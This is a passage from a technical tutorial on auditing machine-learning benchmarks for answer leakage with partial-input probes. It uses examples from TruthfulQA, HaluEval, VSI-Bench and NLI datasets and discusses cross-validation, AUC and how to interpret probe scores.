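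The 6% figure is probably too low, because a model can guess the question correctly without using it to choose the answer. TruthfulQA's options are often complete statements about a familiar myth, so a model could easily guess the question but still choose by picking the odd one out, which earlier researchers had found to work well on the benchmark's original version. The method can also overcount shortcuts, since it counts one when a model guesses the question wrong but gets the answer right by luck. The judge also makes mistakes, agreeing with human annotators on 82% of items, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%.

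In normal use, where models receive the complete items, the flagged cues may or may not affect scores. Ten models tested this way averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged items, which gives no sign that they relied on the shortcuts.

A model that sees only the four answer options can sometimes work out the missing question. This is a real ability in the model, but it also reveals a defect in the benchmark, though a milder one than a word that gives away the answer. Such an item can test knowledge of the subject, but not whether the model understood the question.

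### Matching the probe to the purpose

It is usually sensible to start with the model that needs the least compute and move to a stronger one when the score is low or the purpose requires it.

| Purpose | Visible input | Probe | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen for leaks | one part of the text, or the metadata | Naive Bayes, logistic regression or fastText | a high score is hard to explain as reasoning; a low one settles little |
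| List the words that leak | the same | linear model over word counts | the weights name the cues, but a deep network may rank them differently |
| Look for a shortcut when nothing can be hidden | the whole input | a model too simple for the task | suspicious if it nearly matches a strong model |
| Estimate how much a benchmark leaks | options only, or text without the image | fine-tuned language model, alone or beside a random forest | a lower limit on the leak |
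| Separate benchmark quirks from general knowledge | text without the image | one language model, before and after training | the gain from training is mostly quirks |
| Review single multiple-choice items | options only | vote of strong models, plus a check of the guessed question | a list of items for a person to inspect |
| Test whether the evidence matters | everything, with the evidence shuffled | fine-tuned transformer | trust a result near zero only if strong models repeat it |

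## Running the probe on a benchmark

Once an auditor has chosen what to hide and which model to train, the rest of the audit is mostly routine, but the data split and the score still need care. A careless split can introduce a leak that isn't in the dataset, and a badly chosen score can cause the auditor to miss a real one.

### The procedure

1. Fix the restricted input, and write it down before training anything. An auditor who tries ten inputs and reports only the best score has tuned the audit on the test data.
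2. Calculate what a model could score without learning anything from the input. For multiple-choice questions, the chance baseline is the average of $1/m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number of options for question $i$. The majority baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer, preferably worked out for each type of question.
3. Divide the items into groups called folds, usually five. Keep related items in the same fold, such as the two answers to one question, near-duplicates, or all the questions about one video.
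4. Train the probe on four folds and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each fold has been the test fold once. This is cross-validation.
5. Report accuracy and AUC, each with an interval, beside the baselines.
6. Give each example a leak score, which is the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer while that example was in the test fold.

Careless splitting can raise or lower the probe's score. If two copies of an item land in different folds, a probe that memorises its training data gets the second copy right from memory. If the true and false answers to one question land in different folds, the same probe may link the topic with "true" and then misjudge the false answer, which lowers the score. On VSI-Bench, the set of spatial questions about videos, the random forest in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* scored 43.0% when questions were assigned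 to folds at random and 38.8% when all the questions about a scene were kept in the same fold. The baseline is 34.0%, so nearly half of the apparent leak came from splitting questions about the same scene across folds.

The confidence interval also has to account for the grouping. In a cluster bootstrap, the auditor draws whole pairs at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recalculates the AUC, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single answers would treat the two halves of a pair as independent evidence and usually misstate the uncertainty.

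A permutation test shows what the whole procedure would produce if there were no leak. The auditor swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs, reruns the cross-validation, and does this $B$ times. If $b$ of those runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

so with 10,000 runs it can't fall below about 0.0001.

The leak score of example $i$ is

$$s(x_i)=\hat p_{-k(i)}(y_i\mid v_i)$$

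where $v_i$ is the visible part of the example, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\hat p_{-k(i)}$ is the probe trained without the fold that contains the example. The average of $-\log_2 s(x_i)$ is the probe's average penalty in bits, so the same run also supplies what an auditor needs to estimate V-information. A single high score proves little. On a two-way choice, an overconfident probe that has learned nothing will still give about half of the examples a high score by luck.

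### TruthfulQA with the question hidden

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of superstitions or common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice form puts one correct answer among several wrong ones, and random guessing scores about 22%. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, described a decision tree that could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden.

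The tree has two rules. The first eliminates any answer that implies another answer on the list. Only one answer counts as correct, so if A would make B true, A can't be the correct one. For example, the options for a question about whether anyone can turn water into wine are a plain no, a plain yes, and two versions of yes that mention miracles or Jesus. Either of the last two would make the plain yes true, so the rule eliminates both. The second rule picks the odd one out, which here is the only no. The tree then guesses at random from the smaller of the two rules' candidate sets, so in this case it answers no.

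TurnTrout calculated the 79.6% from hand-made judgements on the same 256 questions that had suggested the rules, so it is not a held-out result. He later warned that a logical error in the labelling might have made it slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules without seeing the questions, the tree scored 66.6%. That is a better estimate of the accuracy the shortcut gives, and it is still higher than the 60% GPT-4 scored at its release with the questions visible. Two hand-written rules are unlikely to overfit much, so they would probably score about the same on new questions of the same kind. Writing the rules on one half of the benchmark and scoring them on the other half would have settled this.

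The benchmark's creators responded with a binary version, in which each question has one correct answer and one wrong answer. They picked the wrong answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length. With only two options, neither can be the odd one out. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the binary version than on the old one, and they took this as a sign that models hadn't been exploiting the extra options much. This is weak evidence, because guessing alone gets 50% on the new version.

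*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) audited the binary version with a logistic regression that receives only six numbers about each answer. That version contains 790 pairs, or 1,580 answers, half of them true. In five-fold cross-validation, with each pair kept in the same fold, the probe classified 68.9% of the answers correctly and had an AUC of 0.715 (95% interval 0.688 to 0.738). When the labels were swapped at random, the AUC averaged 0.497 and typically varied by 0.017, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the result.

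To find out which features mattered, the researchers removed each one in turn and trained the probe again.

| Feature removed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.689 | 0.715 |
| number of negations | 0.625 | 0.641 |
| rate of hedges such as "may" or "usually" | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| number of words | 0.684 | 0.709 |
| average word length | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| distinct words as a share of all words | 0.689 | 0.718 |
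| whether the answer opens with a negation | 0.689 | 0.714 |

Most of the signal comes from negation. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, and "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones. The last row of the table makes negation look less important than it is. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, but removing that feature hardly changes the score because the count of negations already includes the opening word. Removing both negation features lowers the AUC to 0.592. Removing features one at a time can hide the effect of related features, so it helps to remove those together as well. Adding thirteen more negative words, such as "without" and "rarely", to the probe's list made practically no difference.

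The pattern has an innocent explanation, since the truthful answer to a question that invites a misconception is often "no" or "nothing happens". Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, style still shouldn't reveal so much about which answer is true. To support their argument, they had a language model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer opens with a negation, hedges and runs longer, while the true answer is a short, flat statement. The six-feature probe got every pair wrong.

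They then trained nine other classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, using numerical representations of the text from existing language models. Five of the nine did worse than guessing on the reversed pairs. One of these, based on Llama-3.2-3B, scored 26.7% on the reversed pairs but 63.4% on 131 pairs written without any instruction to favour or avoid the cues, so it had evidently learned a good deal about style from TruthfulQA.

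Namjoo and colleagues also point out that 68.9% is higher than the best score (66.9%) on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026. The comparison means little, because the leaderboard measures how well models answer the questions, and strong models come close to human performance on the binary version.

### The same six features on other benchmarks

None of the six features is specific to one benchmark, so Namjoo and colleagues ran the same probe on thirteen more. "Texts" is the number of separate answers, claims or hypotheses that the probe classified.

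| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 20,000 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.970–0.975 |
| MedHallu | 20,000 | 0.742 | 0.821 | 0.816–0.826 |
| TruthfulQA (binary) | 1,580 | 0.689 | 0.715 | 0.688–0.738 |
| MultiNLI | 6,692 | 0.622 | 0.641 | 0.628–0.655 |
| SNLI | 6,607 | 0.558 | 0.591 | 0.578–0.605 |
| MultiRC | 4,848 | 0.605 | 0.588 | 0.574–0.601 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1,908 | 0.727 | 0.580 | 0.547–0.613 |
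| FEVER | 13,332 | 0.548 | 0.578 | 0.568–0.587 |
| ANLI | 2,132 | 0.530 | 0.559 | 0.534–0.584 |
| VitaminC | 54,012 | 0.583 | 0.550 | 0.548–0.552 |
| OpenBookQA | 2,000 | 0.750 | 0.542 | 0.529–0.554 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.618 | 0.525 | 0.505–0.546 |
| PIQA | 3,676 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.501–0.515 |
| RTE | 277 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.435–0.571 |

HaluEval QA tests whether a model can tell an accurate answer from a hallucinated one, which a language model has made up. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Without the length features, the probe's AUC drops from 0.973 to 0.544. TurnTrout had already advised against using HaluEval after finding that a single rule, which calls any answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination, gets 93.3% of the QA part right. The other five features add about one percentage point to that. HaluBench, a later benchmark, shares the flaw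 because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples directly from HaluEval QA. On those examples, the six-feature probe reaches an AUC of 0.971.

MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical research abstract with a hallucinated answer written by a language model. Length matters here too, but word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all six features. In both benchmarks, a human wrote one side of the pair and a machine wrote the other, which makes a difference in style almost inevitable. Having a machine write everything doesn't help much. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned their options-only probe on a copy of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that generates the questions and options from documents. The probe scored 61% on this copy, compared with 39% on the original MMLU.

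The audit needs AUC as well as accuracy because unbalanced labels can inflate accuracy. In OpenBookQA, each question has three wrong options and one right one, so a classifier that calls every option wrong scores 75%, the same as the probe. The probe's AUC of 0.542 is a fairer measure. On VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, removing the length features lowers the AUC from 0.550 to 0.503, close to guessing, while accuracy stays at 58.3% because it reflects only the balance of the labels.

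Sample size affects how to interpret an AUC near 0.5. PIQA's AUC of 0.509 is statistically distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.021), but the difference is far too small to matter in practice. RTE's AUC is 0.500, but with only 277 texts the interval extends to 0.571, so RTE could leak more than VitaminC does and this audit would not show it.

The table's order doesn't show which datasets leak most overall. SNLI scores only 0.591, largely because the six features don't capture the telltale words that let fastText label two thirds of SNLI's hypotheses correctly. Namjoo and colleagues designed the features with TruthfulQA in mind. They describe the results for other datasets as a shared check and don't claim to have searched each one thoroughly.

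### Why train on the test set?

Training on the test set, normally cheating, makes sense in an audit because the test set is what the audit examines. The probe needs examples to learn the benchmark's regularities, and many benchmarks have no separate training set. Chandak and colleagues split the test set in half where necessary, but this scores only half of the questions. Cross-validation scores every question, each with a probe that was not trained on that question's answer.

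*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* calls this the Test-set Stress-Test and runs it with two probes that receive no images.

The first is Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it once for each of five folds with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a multiple-choice question, the leak score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is a measure of relative accuracy that gives partial credit for near misses. The researchers also recorded how much each score exceeded the model's score before fine-tuning.

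The second probe is a random forest. Its inputs are features that a program extracts from the question text, such as the objects mentioned and the number of options, and statistics from the training folds, such as the average size of a dishwasher. Someone has to write a new extraction program for each benchmark.

The results changed considerably between the paper's first version in November 2025 and its revision in October 2026. The table gives the language model's blind scores and gains in percentage points.

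| Benchmark | First version: before and after training | Gain, first version | Gain, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 25.0 → 56.4 | +31.4 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 40.1 → 73.4 | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 35.3 → 41.7 | +6.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.9 → 43.5 | +8.6 | −0.7 |

The revised gains are the ones to use. They are about half their original size or less on most of the benchmarks, but the two template-based benchmarks, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, still show by far the largest gains.

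Even the revised figure for CV-Bench is uncertain. Before training, the model often began its answer with a word when the test expected an option letter, and the researchers gave those answers the credit a random guess would earn. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points, but part of that gain would have come from the model learning the answer format. The gain also varied from 13 to 18 points across repeated runs on CV-Bench, whereas repeated runs on VSI-Bench differed by less than a point.

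### When the audit itself leaks

The random forest's score on CV-Bench fell even more, from 75.5% in the first version to 56.1% in the revision, where chance is 41.8%. On VSI-Bench it barely changed, from 43.5% to 43.0%. The difference is most likely due to a mistake that is easy to make in any audit with hand-built features.

For a question about whether a lamp is to the left or right of a chair, a legitimate feature would be how often "left" was the correct answer for lamps and chairs in the training folds. A leaky feature would be how often *this question's correct answer* was correct for lamps and chairs in those folds. Both use only training statistics, but to calculate the leaky one, the program must look up the answer it is about to predict, so the feature's value carries information about that answer.

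The revised paper excludes such features from every score it reports. Among the features it lists, the excluded ones occur in three of CV-Bench's four question types but in only one of VSI-Bench's, which fits the pattern of the drop. The paper also gives a simple way to check for these features, which is to shuffle the labels in the test fold and recompute the features. Any feature whose value changes depends on the answers and must be excluded.

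### Cheap and costly probes

On VSI-Bench, the forest scored 43.0%, about the same as the fine-tuned language model, which scored between 42.6% and 42.8% in repeated runs. Running the language model was still useful because the two had learned different things. Keeping all the questions about a scene in one fold lowered the forest's score by more than four points but reduced the language model's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0.

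The two probes also flag different questions. When the researchers used them to select questions for removal, 68 of the language model's 200 selections were also among the forest's 1,000. Two random selections of those sizes from VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions would share about 39, so the overlap is small but larger than expected by chance. The forest selected 31.2% of the questions about object size, while the language model selected 0.4%. Part of the difference may come from the ranking method, since the researchers ranked questions by the rise in leak score for the language model and by the leak score itself for the forest.

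The forest's main advantage is that an auditor can see which features it uses. On questions about the size of an object, it scores 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for the frequency baseline, and it relies almost entirely on the average size of that type of object. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90.4 cm along their longest side and vary by only 3.4 cm, so someone who knows the typical size could answer without watching the video. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm but vary by 55.8 cm, so their average is much less useful. Removing the dishwashers or adding some of unusual sizes would fix the problem. A fine-tuned language model is harder to act on because it gives each question a score without a reason.

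On the binary version of TruthfulQA, the six-feature probe scores 68.9%, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B of Chandak and colleagues scores 83%. The two tests differ, so the 14-point gap can't simply be read as additional leakage that only the larger model could find. The six-feature probe classifies each answer separately, while Qwen3-4B is given both and picks one, which is easier when the difference between them gives the answer away. Qwen3-4B can also use general knowledge, such as that watermelon seeds don't grow in the stomach. The six-feature probe has no such knowledge, so its score, though lower, is better evidence of a flaw in style.

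Neither number is an upper limit. When two labels are equally common, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

$$\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if correct and incorrect answers have exactly the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. As Chandak and colleagues note, a single classifier only sets a lower limit on this separation. For the six features, 68.9% implies a distance of at least about 0.38, sampling error aside. A different probe might find more, and it need not be a huge one. Chandak and colleagues also got well above chance by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

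There is good evidence that models can use the shortcuts these probes find. The paper that introduced the Test-set Stress-Test fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, which takes video as input, on 10,000 new questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench's. Its score on the benchmark rose from 37.0% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore possible without the video, but a developer who saw only the scores with video would have thought that the model had become much better at understanding space.

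The choice of probe influences how individual questions rank more than the probe's settings do. Changing the number and depth of the forest's trees barely affected its ranking (the rank correlation stayed at 0.99 or above). Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, a language model of similar size, gave a rank correlation of only 0.58, and about 60% of the thousand leakiest questions stayed the same. Leak scores are therefore a reasonable way to decide which questions to read first, but a question that only one probe flags needs human review before it is deleted.

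## What a high or low score does and does not show

A probe's score measures how well one model predicts one set of labels from one restricted input. The score alone does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts or that large models rely on shortcuts in it, though auditors usually want to draw conclusions of this kind.

### A low score does not clear the dataset

Even when a hypothesis-only probe and a premise-only probe both score at chance, a trivial cue may give away every label if a model needs both sentences to detect it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built NLI data like this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They put a meaningless code word in each premise (A, C or E) and another in each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the two words together determine the label.

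| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and once in every column. If the nine combinations are equally common, a probe that sees only the premise word A faces three equally likely labels:

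$$P(\text{entailment}\mid A)=P(\text{neutral}\mid A)=P(\text{contradiction}\mid A)=\tfrac13$$

The same holds for the other five words, so no rule that reads only one sentence can score above 33.3%. A model that reads both sentences can look up the label in the table and score 100%.

These figures are exact only when the nine combinations make up the whole dataset. If the code words appear in real SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only probe can still use the ordinary telltale words, but it can't detect the code.

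Feng and colleagues then looked for a cue of this kind in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone, 74.6% from the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, and 88.3% from both full sentences. Adding the noun therefore reduced the hypothesis-only model's errors by 15%. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the hypothesis-only model incorrectly predicted entailment. With the added noun "camera", the model correctly predicted contradiction, and the most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues call the noun an artifact because it looks useless to a person. That label may be a little harsh, since people facing a camera do tend to smile, but the model still got the answer without being given the premise's description of what the boy was doing.

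A good check after a low score is to restore a small piece of the hidden input, such as one noun or the words that both sentences share.

Probe scores need particularly careful interpretation when a dataset's designers have filtered it against a probe. The designers of SWAG, which tests whether models can predict how everyday scenes continue, chose wrong endings that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the first baseline scored 59% on SWAG and that BERT later reached 86%. Feng and colleagues take BERT's success as a sign that such filtering can produce data just hard enough to fool the classifiers used as the filter.

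In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. They kept only sentence pairs that both a word-count classifier and DeBERTa had misclassified. Models prompted with the hypothesis alone then scored 21–29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and Chomphooyod and colleagues took this as evidence that the benchmark was robust to artifacts.

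A score below a third is weak evidence that the benchmark has no shortcuts. Prompting can miss cues that a trained probe would find, as it did with GoldenSwag. The filter also removes items on which familiar cues point to the right label and keeps items on which they point to the wrong one, which would push a model that follows those cues below chance. In that case the hypotheses still carry information about the labels, and a probe trained on part of the benchmark could learn to reverse the rule. Uneven labels could also produce a score below a third, so an auditor should check the label counts first and then train a new probe with cross-validation.

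### Do stronger models use the cue?

A high score shows that a model could do well while ignoring the hidden part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote the hidden part and checked whether the answer changed, to test whether models that see the full input actually ignore that part (*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*).

The two researchers started from SNLI test examples that were likely to contain cues, because either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa (a successor of BERT) or a fastText classifier had labelled them correctly. One researcher rewrote the premise to change the correct label, keeping the hypothesis the same. The other labelled the new pair without seeing the intended answer. In one example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise she is walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the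 hypothesis. In the new premise the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

A model that relies on the hypothesis would keep predicting the old label. The table shows the percentage of examples, out of 50 for each change, for which a RoBERTa model trained on both sentences predicted the new label.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
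|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is about 73%. A fastText classifier that was also given both sentences scored 16%, well below chance, because it mostly predicted the old labels. RoBERTa clearly uses the premise, even though its training data was full of cues. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that models might ignore the context, but not proof that they do.

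The paper's title slightly overstates the results. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set and about 18 points lower on the edited pairs. It got only 42% of the changes from neutral to entailment right. With 50 examples, that figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but it is still well below the others. The model may have kept relying on the added details that mark neutral hypotheses in SNLI, or those edits may be harder.

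Editing by hand is slow, but language models can now do much of it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), one model rewrites a text to change only the shortcut, or marks the edit as impossible. A second model judges the rewrite. If the rewrite fails, a third model tries once to correct it, and the researchers discard it if it fails again.

**Swapping instead of editing.** Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, avoid rewriting altogether. Like Shao, they replace the premise $p$ with a premise $p'$ from a random other example, but they count changed answers instead of lost accuracy. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the right answer becomes neutral. A model $M$ that had answered entailment or contradiction should change its mind:

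$$\text{attentiveness}=\Pr\big(M(p',h)\neq M(p,h)\,\big|\,M(p,h)\neq\text{neutral}\big)$$

Fine-tuned models scored between 46.9% and 81.8% on MultiNLI, and between 97% and 100% on RTE, an older dataset of the same kind. Every model scored above 97% on SQuAD2.0, where a model must find a question's answer in a passage or report that there isn't one, although partial-input models also did much better there than the majority baseline. So models ignored half of the input on a different dataset from the one where the other half best predicted the answer.

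Results from the text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3 on MultiNLI show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. The model changed 92.9% of its answers with no worked examples in its prompt, but only 62.0% with three sets of examples, even though its accuracy was higher.

The swap test can also miss shortcuts. A model that predicts entailment whenever the sentences share many words would pass easily, because random pairs share few. The test excludes every example that the model first labels neutral, and it depends on the sentences in each swapped pair being unrelated. On SNLI, only 70% of 50 swapped pairs were neutral, because many captions mention "a man" and readers assume it's the same man. Elazar and colleagues therefore left that dataset out. Anyone who uses the method should read a sample of swapped pairs first.

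According to Schlegel and colleagues, the usual follow-up to finding a cue is to test models on data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) does this with three recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models judge statements about computer-generated scenes, such as whether a cube is narrow enough to fit between two other objects. A tempting cue, such as comparing widths in pixels, gives the right answer for exactly half of the statements. Dan's "shortcut gap" is a model's accuracy on the statements where the cue is right minus its accuracy on the others, in percentage points.

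On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the cue was right and 61% of the time when the cue was wrong, a gap of 35 points. With two possible answers, it therefore agreed with the cue on $50+35/2=67.5\%$ of the statements. Across models and difficulty levels, the gaps ranged from 18 to 37 points.

Even this doesn't prove that a model uses the cue, because the statements where the cue fails may be harder for other reasons. Two of the five spatial relations had that problem, and without them the gaps shrink to between 7 and 29 points. When given the objects' coordinates and each relation's definition, the same models were at least 99% accurate. Evidently they can reason about the relations but make mistakes when reading the layout from the picture. So strong models do sometimes follow a cue, but an auditor has to test this for each model and dataset.

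### Cues, memory or knowledge

A model may also do well on damaged input because it saw the benchmark in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to tell this apart from the use of cues. They gave eight language models, among them OLMo 3, GPT-4o and Grok 4.7, sentence pairs from which they had deleted a whole class of words, such as all the nouns. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

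$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact sentences, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score after the deletion, and $c$ the score for guessing. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on intact MultiNLI pairs and 20.9 points lower without nouns. Guessing gets 33.3%, so GPT-4o kept a little over half of its margin above chance.

The 20.9 already includes a correction for bias towards one answer. Damaged sentences push many models towards a single answer, which lowers accuracy even when they can still distinguish the items. Where a model reports a score for each answer, the researchers first subtract each answer's average score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears to keep 22% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI without this step and 49% with it.

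When nouns were removed, the models that answered directly kept 36–72% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

If memory explained the difference, accuracy should hold up better after the deletions on items whose text appears in the training data. OLMo's training data are public, so a partial check was possible. Of 80 comparisons between items with and without a match, seven had a 95% interval that excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about four, and those seven differences went in both directions.

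Under the shortcut explanation, items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right should instead lose fewer points than the others, as long as the cue words stay. Three of the open models showed this pattern on MultiNLI. When nouns were removed, those items lost 2.0 to 7.5 points less than the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, so that "not" and "never" were gone, they lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more. The other models showed no consistent pattern, so memory could still play a part in their results.

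To rule out memorization, the researchers made 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. Of these items, 168 follow MultiNLI's instructions, 148 avoid its best-known cues, and 52 pair old and new versions of a sentence. The table compares the first two groups.

| | MultiNLI style | Without cues |
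|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only classifier, accuracy | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Language models, accuracy on intact items | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Share kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Share kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Each of the eight models kept more of its score without nouns on the MultiNLI-style items, and the order reversed for all seven models that were also given the version with only nouns and verbs. None of the models could have memorised these items, so cues are enough to produce the pattern. Some caution is needed because most items have a label from only one volunteer, and because hypotheses without cues are longer, so the groups differ in more than their cues.

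The models scored 93% or more on intact items without cues, so they can draw the inference when nothing gives the answer away. On MultiNLI, a model can get the same credit by drawing the inference or by relying on cues, so we can't tell from its score which it did.

A weak probe cannot detect when a strong model answers from prior knowledge. On BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedical research with evidence passages, a classifier that saw only the questions got 64.5% on recent test sets, just below the 64.9% for always giving the more common answer. Yet five language models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance AUC without the evidence, most likely because they had already learned the facts. Testing whether a strong model needs the evidence therefore requires running that model without it.

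### When a predictive feature is legitimate

So far "cue" has meant something that shouldn't predict the answer, but someone has to decide what belongs in that category. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict rule. In a test of language understanding, no single simple feature should say anything about the label. With two labels, every feature $x_i$ should satisfy

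$$p(y\mid x_i)=0.5$$

Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals praise, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and judges the review as a whole. A model that scores well by spotting "amazing" has learned how often reviewers use the word in positive and negative reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that this is useful for sorting reviews, but claim that we learn little from it about whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

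They also show how easily such correlations arise. Suppose that a writer starts from balanced examples but throws away a fraction $r$ of those in which "amazing" appears in a negative review. All of the positive examples with the word survive, along with a share $1-r$ of the negative ones, so

$$p(\text{positive}\mid\text{amazing})=\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.1, the result is 52.6%. A standard test for whether an observed share $\hat p$ differs from the expected $p_0$ uses

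$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs. At 52.6%, a word that occurs 100 times gives a $z$ of about 0.5, which is unremarkable. One that occurs 10,000 times gives about 5.3, which is overwhelming evidence of the same slight bias. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes more words look suspicious without making any of them more harmful. It helps to report the size of the correlation beside its significance.

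Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that informative words appear even when nobody has biased the data. Suppose each review contains "is" or "isn't" followed by an adjective. If 90% of positive reviews contain "is delicious" and 10% contain "isn't disappointing", and negative reviews use negation just as rarely, "delicious" will appear in a positive review 90% of the time. Writers would have to use negation in exactly half of their sentences to make both the adjective and the negation uninformative, and no one writes that way.

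Eisenstein proposes checking whether replacing a word changes the correct label. In a dataset whose reviewers love pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the opinion, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. "Pizza" will probably stop predicting praise among other reviewers, whereas the link between "amazing" and praise depends on the word's meaning. Statistics from the dataset alone can't separate the two cases, so someone who knows the task has to make that judgment.

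*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines two quantities that describe how a feature relates to a label. The **probability of necessity** is the chance that the label would change if the feature did. The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" in an NLI hypothesis is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with the rest of the input.

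The right test depends on the feature. For a director's name, an auditor changes the name and checks that the model's answer stays the same. For "not", changing the word should often change the answer, so the auditor keeps it and changes the rest of the sentence. It is hard to run this second test without other differences affecting the score. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on two sets of non-entailed sentence pairs in which the sentences share most of their words. It got 56.2% right on HANS, a purpose-built challenge set, and 93.6% on pairs from MultiNLI. HANS also requires understanding grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, so the low score there reflects more than reliance on shared words.

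Schwartz and Stanovsky add that the strict rule has no natural stopping point. If designers stop single words from predicting the label, a model can still use pairs of words, and if they balance every combination, the model has nothing left to learn. They also argue that understanding includes some default expectations, such as the expectation that people are happy to receive a gift.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different purposes in mind. The word "amazing" is good evidence for a system that sorts real reviews, but it is a flaw in a test of whether a model combines the meanings of words if that word alone is enough to answer most of the items. An auditor should write down the purpose before treating a predictive word as a leak. The same applies to a chain of thought, where words that predict the answer may also carry the evidence for it.

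### False alarms

Sometimes a high score doesn't even reflect a regularity in the dataset.

A probe can score well on a small test set by chance. On 100 two-way items, a probe that guesses will score 60% or more about once in 35 attempts. Related items make this problem worse. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, ran repeated tests on only eight cases and at first found two significant differences, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.019. Neither was significant when the analysis treated each case, rather than each run, as the independent unit.

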